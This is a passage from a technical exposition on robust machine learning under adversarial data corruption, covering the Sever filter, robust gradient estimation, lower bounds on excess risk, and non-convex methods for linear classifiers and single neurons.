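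When the variance is high, the corrupted gradients must account for most of the total score. Clean gradients vary by at most σ² around their own mean, so they can have high scores only if the overall mean has moved away from theirs. If an ε fraction of corrupted gradients moves the overall mean by δ, those gradients must be about δ/ε from the clean mean on average. They then add at least δ²/ε to the average score, while the shift in the mean adds about δ² through the clean gradients. Each round therefore deletes at least as many corrupted examples as clean ones on average.

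This holds only on average, and an unlucky run can delete more clean data. The proof bounds the number of corrupted examples still present plus the number of clean ones deleted. This sum starts at εn and does not rise on average, so with probability at least 9/10 it never exceeds 10εn. For ε = 1%, the filter might discard up to a tenth of the clean data. By Cauchy–Schwarz, losing a 10ε share of the clean gradients still moves their average by at most order σ√ε.

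The multiple of σ² at which the filter stops affects the constants. The proof uses 12 where the example above used 2. With 12, the ten gradients at +20 would survive, and the adversary could move them out to about +33 and shift the mean by 0.33. This shift is still of order √ε, but it is more than three times as large as before.

### What Sever guarantees

The theorem requires a set of at least (1 − ε)n clean examples that meets two conditions at every w in W. The variance of their gradients is at most σ² in every direction, and their average gradient is within σ√ε of the clean gradient ∇F(w). If the learner in step 1 finds γ-approximate stationary points of whatever data it receives, Sever returns weights ŵ that, with probability at least 9/10, satisfy

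‖∇F(ŵ)‖ ≤ γ + O(σ√ε),

where O(·) hides a constant factor. When Sever stops, the average gradient of the remaining data is at most γ because of the learner, and it is close to the clean gradient because no direction has excessive variance.

The theorem does not assume convexity, and its bound does not contain d, unlike the one for clipping by length.

For convex risks, the earlier step from gradient bias to excess risk applies with b of order σ√ε. When γ is negligible, the excess risk is of order

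- Dσ√ε if F is convex,
- εσ²/μ if F is μ-strongly convex.

A single σ for every w suits the logistic and hinge losses because their gradients are the input times a number between −1 and 1. A bound on the variance of mean-zero inputs therefore also bounds the second moment of the gradients at every w. For the squared loss, a single σ is unsuitable because the gradient noise grows with the distance from w*. With standard Gaussian inputs, the gradient's variance in the worst direction is σ_noise² + 2‖w − w*‖². Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore allow a standard deviation of up to σ₀ + σ₁‖w − w*‖. They run Sever repeatedly, each time restricting the search to a smaller ball around the last answer. If μ is at least a constant times σ₁√ε, the radius halves with each run, and the final excess risk is of order εσ₀²/μ, the same order as with a constant standard deviation σ₀.

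The condition on μ requires curvature to outweigh the part of the adversary's influence that grows with distance. If the condition fails, forged examples can push the weights outwards at least as strongly as the clean loss pulls them back.

Some of these first theorems require an enormous number of examples. For linear regression on inputs with bounded fourth moments, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the error in the weights is of order √ε, given on the order of d⁵/ε² examples. With 100 features and ε = 1%, that is 10¹⁴ examples, before constants. For the hinge and logistic losses, they need only about d/ε examples, or 10,000 in this case. But when the weights have no fixed bound, and assuming that few inputs lie near any hyperplane, their bound on the excess loss is of order ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 at ε = 1%.

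### Why εσ²/μ cannot be improved

A quadratic loss with no inputs at all shows that the strongly convex rate is the best possible under these assumptions. Let each example be a label y with loss

(μ/2)(w − y/μ)².

The gradient is μw − y, so the risk is μ-strongly convex and the gradient's variance is the variance of y. The best weight is E[y]/μ, so learning it amounts to estimating the mean of y.

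Suppose a share ε of the labels is σ/√ε and the rest are 0. The mean is σ√ε, and the variance is σ²(1 − ε), within the permitted σ². In the mirror-image case, the non-zero labels are −σ/√ε and the mean is −σ√ε. In either case, the adversary reverses the sign of each non-zero label with probability one half. This changes about ε/2 of the labels, well within its budget, and makes the two cases look identical.

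The two best weights are σ√ε/μ and −σ√ε/μ, so any estimate is at least σ√ε/μ away from one of them. Its excess risk in that case is at least

(μ/2) · (σ√ε/μ)² = εσ²/(2μ).

With ε = 1% and σ = 1, the labels are 0 in 99% of examples and either all 10 or all −10 in the rest, so the hidden means are 0.1 and −0.1. For μ = 0.1, the excess risk is at least 0.05.

The same labels give a lower bound in the convex case. With loss −yw and w between −D/2 and D/2, any choice of w has an excess risk of at least σD√ε/2 under one of the two distributions. Gao and colleagues state a lower bound of this order, plus a term of order σD√(d/n) that remains without corruption. Their printed proof of the corruption term uses a different pair of distributions, one with labels of both signs and one with only positive labels. That pair does not prove the claim, because when both signs are equally common, the risk is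 zero for every w, so a learner that always returns the largest permitted w is optimal under both distributions. Using the mirror-image pair above instead repairs the proof.

The adversary in these examples changed only labels, so forging inputs does not raise the best achievable order of error when the learner knows only a bound on the variance of the gradients. It does change which algorithms achieve that order, because one forged input can ruin plain SGD.

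Stronger assumptions about the clean gradients can bring the error below √ε. If the gradients are known to be Gaussian, for example, a few labels at ten standard deviations are easy to recognize as corrupted. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, every method for estimating a mean that beat √ε at the time required either strong assumptions of this kind or a very large amount of computation.

### The original experiments

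Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever in 2019 on two linear models, with a simpler filter than the one in their theorem. The filter ran for a fixed number of rounds, and each round deleted a fixed share of the examples, those with the highest scores. They chose the share using the true corruption fraction, which a real user would have to guess. The adversary could add forged examples but not remove clean ones.

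The six baselines were training without any defence, RANSAC, and four filters that rank examples by the size of the input, the loss, the length of the gradient, or its distance from the average gradient. RANSAC fits models to small random subsets in the hope that one of them is clean. This is unlikely with many features, because a subset needs at least as many examples as the model has weights. With 410 weights and 10% corruption, a subset of the minimum size is clean with probability about 10⁻¹⁹.

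**Spam.** The model for the Enron emails was a support vector machine, a linear classifier that uses the hinge loss. The corrupted points came from a poisoning attack that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang published in 2018, run with 96 different settings. At ε = 1%, Sever's worst test error was 7.3%, a little over half that of the best baseline. No single attack caused high error in all the baselines, so the range of baseline errors given earlier combines results from different attacks.

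At ε = 3%, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%. The error stayed at or below 7% for 42 of 48 attacks, but in the other six the filter missed some forgeries in the first round. The trained model classified these correctly by a large enough margin that their hinge loss and its gradient were zero, so the filter could not detect them. After the filter deleted the other forgeries and the model changed, it misclassified the remaining ones, and their scores rose sharply. A third round brought the error to at most 7.4% for all six attacks. The authors added that round after seeing the failures, so this figure is less convincing than the one for ε = 1%.

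In the drug design experiment, the task was to predict the activity of proteins from 410 features, using ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared weights) on 3,084 training examples. The adversary tried to make the model useless by driving all its weights to zero. Ridge regression returns w = 0 exactly when Σ yᵢxᵢ = 0, so the adversary only has to add forgeries that together cancel the real data's contribution to this sum. The adversary can spread the cancellation over many forgeries, so none needs an unusual input or a high loss.

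With 10% forged data, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the baselines and 1.23 for training on uncorrupted data. Most baselines did worse than no defence because they mainly deleted real examples, which increased the forgeries' share. Histograms of the scores explained this, since the forgeries lay in the middle of the range by input size or loss but at the far end by Sever's score.

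These results are good evidence that filtering by variance works better than filtering by size or loss, but they don't test the theorem, which requires far more data than the Enron experiment had. Even if it required only d/ε examples, that would be about 500,000 emails at ε = 1%, more than 100 times the size of the training set. Real data can also have a few directions in which clean gradients vary a lot. The learner then needs a large σ, which lets the adversary shift the gradient estimate further in every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues name this uniform bound σ as the main assumption to relax.

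### A robust gradient at every step

Sever trains first and filters afterwards, but a learner can instead filter before each gradient step. It computes the gradients of all examples at the current weights, replaces their average with a *robust gradient estimate*, and takes an ordinary gradient step. An ε share of arbitrary gradients cannot move this estimate far. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) developed this approach independently of Sever in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*. They consider convex risks under further regularity conditions, for data that are either Huber-contaminated or clean but heavy-tailed.

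For a strongly convex risk, it is easy to see where such a method ends up. Suppose that at distance r from w*, the robust estimate has an error of at most ar + b. The clean gradient pulls the weights towards w* with a strength of at least μr, so sufficiently small steps make progress as long as μr > ar + b. If a < μ, the weights approach w* until their distance is about

b/(μ − a).

When a = σ₁√ε and b = σ₀√ε, up to constants, repeated runs of Sever require the same condition, a < μ.

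Filtering at every step has a theoretical advantage over Sever, which needs one set of clean examples whose gradients behave well at every w. If the filter runs at every step, that set can differ from one w to the next, which is an easier condition to meet. Diakonikolas and colleagues also describe this variant in an appendix, but they found it somewhat slower in practice, partly because it keeps no record between steps of which examples it has filtered out.

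Gao and colleagues use robust gradient estimation in an optimal method for convex risks under strong contamination. For a fixed w, a robust estimate has an error of order σ√ε once the number of examples n is about d/ε. It needs this many because clean data can contain rare, long gradients. Even with bounded variance, some clean gradients can have length σ√(d/ε), and one of them adds σ²d/(εn) to the sample variance in its own direction. If n is much smaller than d/ε, a single clean example can therefore look like a corrupted one.

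However, the weights that the algorithm visits depend on the data, so the estimate has to be good at each of the infinitely many w it might reach. Gao and colleagues therefore have the algorithm round the current weights to the nearest point on a fine grid before estimating a gradient. If F is L-smooth and this point is within σ√ε/L, rounding changes the clean gradient by at most σ√ε. The number of grid points is exponential in d, but the number of examples needed to cover them all depends on the logarithm of that number, so about d/ε examples are again enough. The algorithm can round each weight without storing the grid.

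With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors in the statistical term, the average of the iterates then has an excess risk of order

σD(√ε + √(d/n)).

This matches the lower bound. Only F has to be smooth, and the method does not need Sever's bound on how far any clean gradient can be from the average. If F is not smooth but its slope is at most G₀, the learner can smooth it by evaluating each example's gradient at weights shifted by a small random amount. The factor σ then becomes σ + G₀. The learner does not need to know σ, since a preliminary run of the filter gives a usable estimate.

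The method of Gao and colleagues greatly improves on Sever's sample size. Diakonikolas and colleagues had claimed that about dB²/(εσ²) examples suffice for Sever, where B is the greatest distance between a clean example's gradient and the average gradient. If gradients vary equally in all directions, B² is at least dσ². For 1,000 weights and ε = 1%, Sever's bound is then at least about 10⁸ examples, compared with about 10⁵ for the newer method.

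Gao and colleagues also argue that the original claim's proof is faulty, and they add a term dB⁴/σ⁴, which is 10⁹ in the same example. This term looks avoidable. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that the squared component of a gradient's noise lies between 0 and B². The multiplicative form of Chernoff's inequality also uses the fact that these squares average at most σ², and it gives the original figure. With or without the added term, the figure is far larger than d/ε.

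For linear models, a simpler argument can replace the grid. If the loss has slope at most G, every gradient is the input multiplied by a number between −G and G. When the clean inputs are well behaved, so are their products with any such numbers, and therefore so are the gradients at every w. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) uses this in a method that also protects against a difference between training and test data. The method needs about d/ε examples, and its error is of order ‖w*‖sG√ε, where s² bounds the variance of the inputs in every direction. This bound depends on the size of the best weights, ‖w*‖, instead of the diameter D, which can be much larger.

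Their well-behaved sets are stable. A set of points is (ε, δ)-stable if deleting any fraction ε of them moves the mean by at most δ and changes the variance in any direction by at most δ²/ε, both measured relative to the natural spread. If the variance is bounded, δ is of order √ε. Lighter tails can give a smaller δ, which reduces the error of the robust mean.

### Computing cost and what remains of SGD

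Most of the computation in filtering goes into finding the direction of greatest variance among n gradients of length d. Repeatedly multiplying by the n × d matrix of gradients finds it approximately, and each multiplication takes on the order of nd operations, about as many as one pass of gradient descent on a linear model. Li and colleagues point to estimators that need only a logarithmic number of passes over the data. The matrix has 21 million entries for the Enron emails, which is manageable, but for a neural network with a billion weights and a million training examples it would have 10¹⁵, which is too many to store.

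The methods differ mainly in how often they filter. Sever filters only after training has finished, and its experiments used two to four rounds. Diakonikolas and colleagues chose this design because a filtering step takes more computation than a step of gradient descent, and when they filtered more often, few of the filtering steps removed anything. The method of Gao and colleagues filters at each of about LD/(σ√ε) steps, which is 200 steps for L = σ = 1, D = 20 and ε = 1%. Its total computation is still polynomial in all the parameters.

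Later work tries to reduce the number of steps. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) uses an estimator from this literature in accelerated gradient methods for strongly convex risks. On clean problems, acceleration reduces the number of steps from order L/μ to order √(L/μ). *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method* (2023) also robustly estimates the matrix of second derivatives, which allows much longer steps when the curvature differs between directions but requires a robust estimate of a d × d matrix at each step.

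Of these methods, only Sever can use SGD itself, as the learner in step 1. SGD then runs unchanged between rounds of filtering, but Sever has to revisit stored data, so it does not work on a stream that the learner sees once. The published experiments used other algorithms for both linear problems, so they do not test Sever with SGD. The methods that filter at every step use all the data each time, so they are robust versions of gradient descent, without the random sampling that reduces the computation in each step of SGD.

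Filtering within each small batch would preserve the sampling in stochastic gradient descent, but the filter's guarantees do not apply to batches that small. When ε = 1%, a batch of 32 examples has a 28% chance of containing a corrupted example, but for a model with 1,000 weights, a batch would need about 100,000 examples before unusual variance reliably indicated corruption.

### Correct labels on chosen inputs

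An adversary who controls inputs can do harm even when every label is correct. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) study an adversary who sees n clean examples and adds any others it chooses, all correctly labeled. The learner then has to classify new inputs from the clean distribution. They assume that the correct rule belongs to the learner's class and fits all the data. Without the added examples, the best possible expected error is of order d/n, where d is now the VC dimension.

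Every binary classification algorithm that was known to achieve this rate loses that guarantee when extra examples are added, even if the added examples are all correct. The one-inclusion graph algorithm is affected most. With n added examples, its expected error can be 1/4 however large n is, even for a class of VC dimension 1.

In the usual analysis of this algorithm, the test input is shuffled in among the training inputs. If the algorithm had to predict each of these labels from all the others, it would make only a few mistakes in total. The test input is equally likely to be any of these inputs, so the algorithm's error on it is small. The adversary breaks this symmetry, for example by placing a companion next to every training input, so that only the test input lacks one. A guarantee of few mistakes in total then no longer helps, because the algorithm may make one of them on the test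 input every time.

Error rises much less for methods that take a majority vote among rules trained on large subsets. A constant number of added examples can raise their error to order d·log(n/d)/n. ERM's error is at most this order however many examples the adversary adds, because any rule that fits all the data also fits the n clean examples, so the standard guarantee still holds. If the adversary must choose its additions before seeing the clean data, the one-inclusion graph algorithm is optimal again. Larsen and colleagues leave open whether some other algorithm can reach d/n against an adversary that sees the clean data first.

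The robustness of ERM helps methods that minimise a training loss, but it depends on the class containing a rule that fits all the data. The earlier example had 99 points with y = x and x = ±1. If the true relationship levels off, so that y = 1 for every x above 1, the adversary can add the point (100, 1), whose label is correct. No line through the origin fits all 100 points, and the absolute error is now 99|w − 1| + 100|w − 0.01|, which is smallest at w = 0.01, so this one point reduces the fitted slope from 1 to 0.01.

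Filtering can limit this damage because a leverage point's gradient can be just as unusual when its label is correct as when it is false. Under the strong contamination model, a correctly labeled leverage point is still a corruption because its input does not come from the clean distribution.

### Labels against features, by assumption on the inputs

The advantage an adversary gains by controlling the inputs depends on what the learner knows about the clean inputs. The table gives upper bounds on the gradient bias b for the logistic loss, assuming clean inputs with mean zero and at least about d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. In the first two rows, the learner rejects any input longer than 1. "Filtered" means that the learner uses a robust gradient estimate like the ones in Sever or in the work of Gao and colleagues.

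Forged inputs can still do harm if only their length is limited. With 1,000 features of equal variance and ε = 1%, the second row bounds the bias at 0.003 for an adversary who flips labels and at 0.013 for one who forges whole examples. The second bound is larger because forged inputs can all point the same way. Filtering reduces it to the same order as the first.

| Clean inputs | Label-only, plain SGD | Strong contamination, plain SGD | Strong contamination, filtered |
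|---|---|---|---|
| Norm at most 1 | ε | 2ε | order ε |
| Norm at most 1, variance at most 1/d in every direction | √(ε/d) | ε + √(ε/d) | order √(ε/d) |
| Standard Gaussian | about ε√(2 log(1/ε)) | unlimited | order √ε |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | unlimited | order √ε |
| No assumption | unlimited | unlimited | no guarantee |

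## Non-convex problems with proofs: linear classifiers and single neurons

Theorems like Sever's guarantee only a small clean gradient, which is usually weak evidence of a good model when the risk is not convex. Linear classifiers and single neurons are exceptions. Their risks are simple enough that we can work out where the stationary points lie, and under suitable assumptions the ones that training reaches are close to the correct weights. For linear classifiers, a non-convex loss has a better guarantee than any convex loss.

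### Why convex losses fail in classification

A classifier can have a small excess risk under the hinge or logistic loss and still make many mistakes. For example, suppose each email has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the feature vectors point in all directions equally often. 99% of the vectors have length 1, and the other 1%, from very long emails, have length 99. The correct label is the sign of x₁. The adversary relabels the long emails by the sign of x₂, which changes about half of their labels, or 0.5% of all labels.

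For the logistic loss, we can calculate what happens exactly. With z = y(w·x),

log(1 + e^(−z)) = log(2cosh(z/2)) − z/2.

The first term is the same for z and −z, so it does not depend on the label. Its average depends only on the length of w because the inputs have no preferred direction. The second term averages to −½w·E[yx], so the minimiser points along E[yx]. The ordinary emails contribute 0.99 × 1 to this average along the first axis, and the long ones contribute 0.01 × 99 along the second, both multiplied by the same constant. The two contributions are equal, so the trained filter is 45 degrees off and misclassifies 25% of all email. The correct filter disagrees with only 0.5% of the corrupted labels.

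Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, prove that a single relabelling of this type makes every convex loss fail, even when the inputs are Gaussian. (A halfspace is a linear classifier.) The loss can be any convex, non-decreasing function of −y(w·x), including the hinge and logistic losses. The adversary picks a radius Z so that only a fraction ε of inputs lie beyond it, then relabels those inputs by a rule whose boundary is roughly perpendicular to the correct one.

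This works because any filter w close to the correct one gets many of the relabelled emails badly wrong. These emails are far away, whereas the ordinary emails that w gets wrong lie near its boundary and have small scores. The slope of a convex loss cannot fall as a mistake gets worse, so the relabelled emails pull on the weights at least as hard, per unit of length, as the ordinary mistakes do. Their feature vectors are also longer, which makes the pull stronger. The pull has a strength of about εZ, and the minimiser tilts by an angle of that order.

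For Gaussian inputs, Z is of order √log(1/ε), so the error is at least of order ε√log(1/ε), which is only slightly worse than ε. If the relabelling rule is perpendicular to the correct one, the calculation with E[yx] gives an error of 1.7% for the logistic loss at ε = 1%, and 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ at ε = 10⁻⁶. The lower bound is larger when the inputs have heavier tails. For log-concave inputs, whose tails can be as heavy as an exponential distribution's, it is of order ε log(1/ε). If the density in two dimensions falls like ‖x‖^(−2−s) for some s > 2, the bound is of order ε^(1−1/s). When s is close to 2, this is nearly √ε, or 10% at ε = 1% if we ignore constants.

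### A non-convex loss that works

To ignore examples that look badly wrong, a loss has to flatten out for them, which makes it non-convex. Diakonikolas and colleagues use a smoothed count of mistakes,

S(−y(w·x)/(τ‖w‖)), where S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The loss lies between 0 and 1, and it is steep only for inputs within a few multiples of τ of the boundary. In the email example with τ = 0.1, the long emails still pull the filter away from the correct rule, but each now counts about as much as one ordinary email. If the filter is tilted by an angle α, the ordinary emails pull it back with strength 0.99·tanh(α/(2τ))/π, and the long ones pull the other way with strength about 0.01/π. The two pulls balance at α ≈ 0.02τ, or 0.002 radians, so the error is 0.06% instead of 25%.

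The general theorem applies to inputs with mean zero and equal variance in all directions. The density of every two-dimensional projection must be bounded below near the origin and fall off fast enough far away. Gaussian and log-concave inputs satisfy these conditions, as do some heavy-tailed inputs. If τ is at least a constant times ε, the gradient has at least a constant length at every w that is not within an angle of order τ of w* or −w*. Any approximate stationary point must therefore lie near w* or −w*.

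The proof compares the contributions of clean and corrupted labels to the gradient. Clean inputs near the boundary of w contribute a pull of constant strength towards w*, while corrupted labels contribute at most order √(ε/τ), by Cauchy–Schwarz. The width τ must therefore be large enough that an adversary cannot mislabel every email in the narrow strip that determines the gradient. But if τ is very large, the loss is almost linear over most inputs, and its minimiser again points roughly along E[yx]. With τ proportional to ε, the error is of order ε.

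Ordinary SGD, with the weights rescaled to length 1 after each step, finds such a point. To reach an error of order ε plus a chosen tolerance α, the learner needs about d/α⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem guarantees only that at least one iterate is good, so the learner counts each one's mistakes on fresh examples and keeps the best. This test also rules out −w*, which gets nearly everything wrong. If ε is unknown, the learner tries several values of τ.

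The theorem gives the order of the error but no useful numerical bound for realistic levels of corruption. For Gaussian inputs, the constants in the proof make the guarantee non-trivial only if fewer than one label in a billion is wrong. The method works well in the email example with 0.5% of labels corrupted, which suggests that the constants are very pessimistic.

### What no fast algorithm can do

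ERM guarantees an error of 2ε, but it is computationally hard. Guarantees of a constant times ε avoid this hardness by making assumptions about the inputs. The results below are for agnostic learning, in which the labels can be arbitrary and the learner competes with the best rule in the class. If the correct rule is linear and the adversary changes an ε share of its labels, the best linear rule has error at most ε on the corrupted labels.

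| | Any inputs, constant multiple of the best error | Gaussian inputs, constant multiple of the best error | Gaussian inputs, best error plus α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | intractable | polynomial time | time d^poly(1/α) |
| ReLU neuron | NP-hard | polynomial time | time d^poly(1/α) |

A ReLU neuron predicts max{0, w·x}, and its error in the table is the mean squared loss. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that, with arbitrary inputs, finding a linear classifier even slightly better than coin tossing is intractable. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) gives the corresponding result for neurons, that getting within a constant factor of the smallest squared loss is NP-hard for both ReLU and sigmoid activations.

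Gaussian or log-concave inputs remove this first kind of hardness for linear classifiers, and similar conditions remove it for ReLU neurons. Minimizing a convex surrogate loss gets within a constant factor of the best error for ReLU neurons, but no convex loss can do this for linear classifiers.

The second kind, which concerns getting within α of the best error, remains even with Gaussian inputs. An algorithm from 2008 does this for linear classifiers, but its running time is d raised to a power that grows with 1/α. If the power were 1/α, then d = 1,000 and α = 1% would mean 10³⁰⁰ operations. Statistical-query lower bounds suggest that no method for classifiers is much faster. They apply to algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, as most forms of gradient descent do, so they don't prove this for all algorithms. In practice, a learner who wants running time polynomial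 in both d and 1/α has to accept a constant factor on the best error.

### Linear classifiers with forged inputs

So far the adversary has changed only labels. Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, also let it forge inputs, a setting called malicious noise. For log-concave inputs with mean zero and equal variance in all directions, their polynomial-time algorithm has an error of order ε, which is optimal up to a constant. Earlier polynomial-time methods had errors of order d^(1/4)ε or roughly √ε, even for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere.

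The algorithm works in rounds and concentrates on borderline examples. Let w be the current filter, with length 1.

1. Keep only the examples in a band around the boundary, |w·x| ≤ β.
2. Minimise the rescaled hinge loss max{0, 1 − y(v·x)/τ} on these examples, with τ proportional to β, over filters v close to w.
3. Rescale the result to length 1, shrink β and the search region by a constant factor, and repeat.

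Outside the band, all filters still under consideration classify almost every input the same way. Inside it, the new filter only has to classify a constant share of inputs correctly, say 90%. The band contains about a β share of the data, so a constant error rate inside it adds only order β to the total error.

Narrow bands also make corruption more concentrated. If ε is 0.1%, a band with 10% of the emails can have at most about 1% of its labels wrong, but a band with 1% of the emails can have 10% wrong. Awasthi and colleagues show that label corruption changes the average hinge loss in a band by at most order √(ε/β). The rounds can therefore continue until β is a constant times ε, which gives a final error of order ε. The sigmoid loss with width τ focuses similarly on borderline examples but needs only one stage. Diakonikolas and colleagues developed it partly because they considered multi-phase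 methods impractical.

The label-only version of the algorithm fails when the adversary can also forge inputs. The adversary can place a wrongly labelled example inside the band but make its input extremely long in other directions. Its score under w is small, but under a slightly different filter v both its score and its hinge loss can be enormous. Awasthi and colleagues prevent this by giving each example a weight representing how likely it is to be clean. They choose the weights so that the weighted variance of v·x is small for every filter v still under consideration.

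This resembles the filter in Sever, but it can be much stricter because it is applied within a narrow band. In directions close to w, the clean inputs in the band have variance only of order β², compared with 1 in a typical direction. Forgeries therefore stand out at sizes that would look normal in the full dataset.

The bands also reduce the number of labels needed, because the learner needs labels only for examples in the current band. The number of labels grows with a power of log(1/α) instead of 1/α, where α is the target error. For example, a company could start with unlabeled emails and have its staff label only the borderline ones.

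Later work concerns the constant factor. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025) studies rules that low-degree polynomials can approximate. Its iterative filter nearly matches the best guarantees for label noise, even when the adversary replaces whole examples. According to *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026), no efficient method was previously known to reach an error of ε plus a small tolerance under strong contamination, even for linear classifiers and Gaussian inputs. Blanc found this error to be optimal when the input distribution is known. The 2026 paper approaches it by running an iterative filter inside a procedure for online convex optimisation, in which a learner updates its choice as new convex losses arrive.

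### Single neurons with corrupted labels

A single neuron predicts f(w·x), where f is a known activation function. Das, Chatterjee and Batra (2026) note in *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* that the risk with the squared loss is globally convex exactly when f is a straight line. Gradient descent can still work without convexity if the gradient always has a component that leads back towards w*.

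This is easiest to see for an activation whose slope always lies between some c > 0 and 1. The leaky ReLU is one, with slope 1 for positive scores and c for negative ones. Write u = w·x and u* = w*·x, and let the adversary change the labels by amounts δ whose root-mean-square over all examples is Δ. Ordinary label noise with mean zero averages out. At a stationary point of the corrupted risk,

E[(f(u) − f(u*)) f′(u)(u − u*)] = E[δ f′(u)(u − u*)].

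Since f increases with slope at least c, the left side is at least c²E[(u − u*)²]. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the right side is at most Δ√E[(u − u*)²]. Dividing gives

√E[(u − u*)²] ≤ Δ/c².

Every stationary point therefore predicts well, whatever the distribution of the inputs. If the adversary changes 1% of the labels by at most 10, then Δ is at most 1, and the scores are off by at most 4 for c = 0.5. For c = 0.1, the bound rises to 100.

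The result doesn't contradict the NP-hardness for ReLU and sigmoid neurons, because their slopes can be zero or arbitrarily close to it. A ReLU neuron whose score is negative for every input predicts zero everywhere and has zero gradient, so gradient descent never changes it, however poor its predictions are. Proofs for these neurons need assumptions on the inputs to ensure that enough examples fall where both the current neuron and the correct one have a positive slope.

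### Thresholded gradient descent

When the adversary can also forge inputs, the last argument fails because an input with a large norm makes the right side large. Rathnashyam and Gittens (2024), in *Iterative Thresholding for Non-Linear Learning in the Strong ϵ-Contamination Model*, combine gradient descent with hard thresholding. Each round again drops the εn worst-fitting examples, but then takes one gradient step on the rest instead of refitting the model.

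The earlier example of 99 points with y = x and x = ±1 shows how this method handles leverage points. If the forged point is (100, −100) and training starts at w = 0, the forged point has a loss of 10,000 and each clean point has a loss of 1, so the learner ignores the forgery from the first step. If the adversary instead uses (100, 0), the model fits the forged point perfectly at w = 0. But the point's gradient there is zero, and once w exceeds 1/101, its loss is higher than that of any clean point. A forged example with a long input therefore goes undetected only while the model fits it.

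For sub-Gaussian inputs and Gaussian label noise with standard deviation σ_noise, the main bound on the distance from w* is of order

σ_noise√(ε log(1/ε)).

The method does better in linear regression, with an error of order σ_noise·ε log(1/ε) if the corrupted inputs are also sub-Gaussian. At ε = 1%, this expression is 0.05σ_noise, compared with 0.21σ_noise for the previous one. Rathnashyam and Gittens attribute the difference to the consistency of least squares, which their proof for the linear case can use.

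The result for sigmoidal neurons such as tanh has two limitations. First, the bound contains a factor 1/c², where c is again the smallest slope at the scores that occur. For tanh this factor is about 6 if all scores lie between −1 and 1, but about 10,000 if they range from −3 to 3, where the neuron is almost saturated. Second, the full theorem has another term, of order ε up to logarithms, that grows with the length of the longest forged input. A forged example that passes the threshold must have a moderate residual, but its gradient is the product of the residual, the slope and the input, so a long input can still make the gradient large. The learner can reject inputs longer than any clean one should be, but clean inputs typically have length √d, so the bound still depends on the dimension.

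### Convex basins for activations that go down as well as up

GeLU, an activation common in language models, is f(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. As z decreases from zero, f falls slightly below zero and then rises back towards it. The inequality behind the leaky ReLU result requires f to be increasing, so that inequality does not apply to GeLU. Das and colleagues give the first efficient guarantee under strong contamination for GeLU and the similar Swish activation. They assume that the inputs are standard Gaussian, the activation is known, and w* has length 1.

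Their method relies on a *convex basin*, a ball around w* within which the population risk is convex, although it may not be convex elsewhere. At w*, the average residual is zero for every input, so the matrix of second derivatives is E[f′(w*·x)²xxᵀ]. If Z is a standard Gaussian variable, the curvature is E[Z²f′(Z)²] in the direction of w* and E[f′(Z)²] in every perpendicular direction. Let μ₀ be the smaller value. For GeLU, these values are 0.58 and 0.46, so μ₀ = 0.46.

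Away from w*, the curvature can fall, but only gradually. At distance r from w*, it differs from its value at w* by at most

3√15·M₁M₂·r,

where M₁ and M₂ bound the fourth-moment averages of f′ and f″ near w*. If the radius R satisfies 6√15·M₁M₂R ≤ μ₀, then at most half the curvature is lost anywhere in the ball, and the risk is μ-strongly convex there with μ = μ₀/2. None of these quantities depends on d, because they are averages over the single number w·x. A basin that shrank as d grew would be of little use, since a learner could hardly find it.

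For GeLU, the condition gives a radius of about 0.04, so the initial weights must point within about 2.3 degrees of w*. The true basin may well be larger, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

**Placing the start inside the basin.** The learner multiplies each input by its label and examines the second moments of the vectors yx. For clean data,

E[y²xxᵀ] = (σ_noise² + E[f(Z)²])I + 2C·w*w*ᵀ, where C = E[f′(Z)² + f(Z)f″(Z)].

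If C is positive, these vectors vary most in the direction of w*. For GeLU without noise, their second moment is 1.40 along w* and 0.43 in each perpendicular direction. An adversary could change the direction of greatest variation with a few long forged vectors, so Das and colleagues find it with a robust version of principal component analysis, which limits the influence of outliers.

The robust estimate can fall short of the largest second moment by a relative error of order √ε. The second moment drops by 2C sin²θ in a direction at angle θ from w*, so θ² can be of order √ε, and the starting point is within order ε^(1/4) of w*. This distance must be smaller than the basin's radius R. With R = 0.04 and all constants set to 1, ε must be below about three in a million.

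The learner also cannot distinguish w* from −w* using second moments. This doesn't matter in phase retrieval, where f(z) = z² and both give the same predictions, but for GeLU the learner has to determine the sign. It can do this from the mean of yx, which equals w*/2 for GeLU. A robust estimate of this mean has an error of order √ε, so normalising it would give a better start than the second moments. With constants again set to 1, ε could then be up to 0.16%. In phase retrieval, the mean of yx is zero, so the learner needs the second moments.

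**Descending inside the basin.** Once the start is in the basin, the problem is like the strongly convex ones discussed earlier. At each step, the learner takes a fresh batch of about d/ε examples and computes a robust estimate of the gradient. As with other robust gradient steps, ε must be small enough for the curvature to outweigh the part of the estimate's error that grows with the distance from w*. A small enough ε also keeps the weights inside the basin. After P steps, the distance from w* is at most

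2R·exp(−Pμ/(L + μ)) + O(σ_noise√ε/μ),

where L is the largest curvature in the basin. For GeLU, μ is 0.23 and L is 0.81, so the first term halves about every three steps. The final error is of order σ_noise√ε, a large improvement on the ε^(1/4) of the start.

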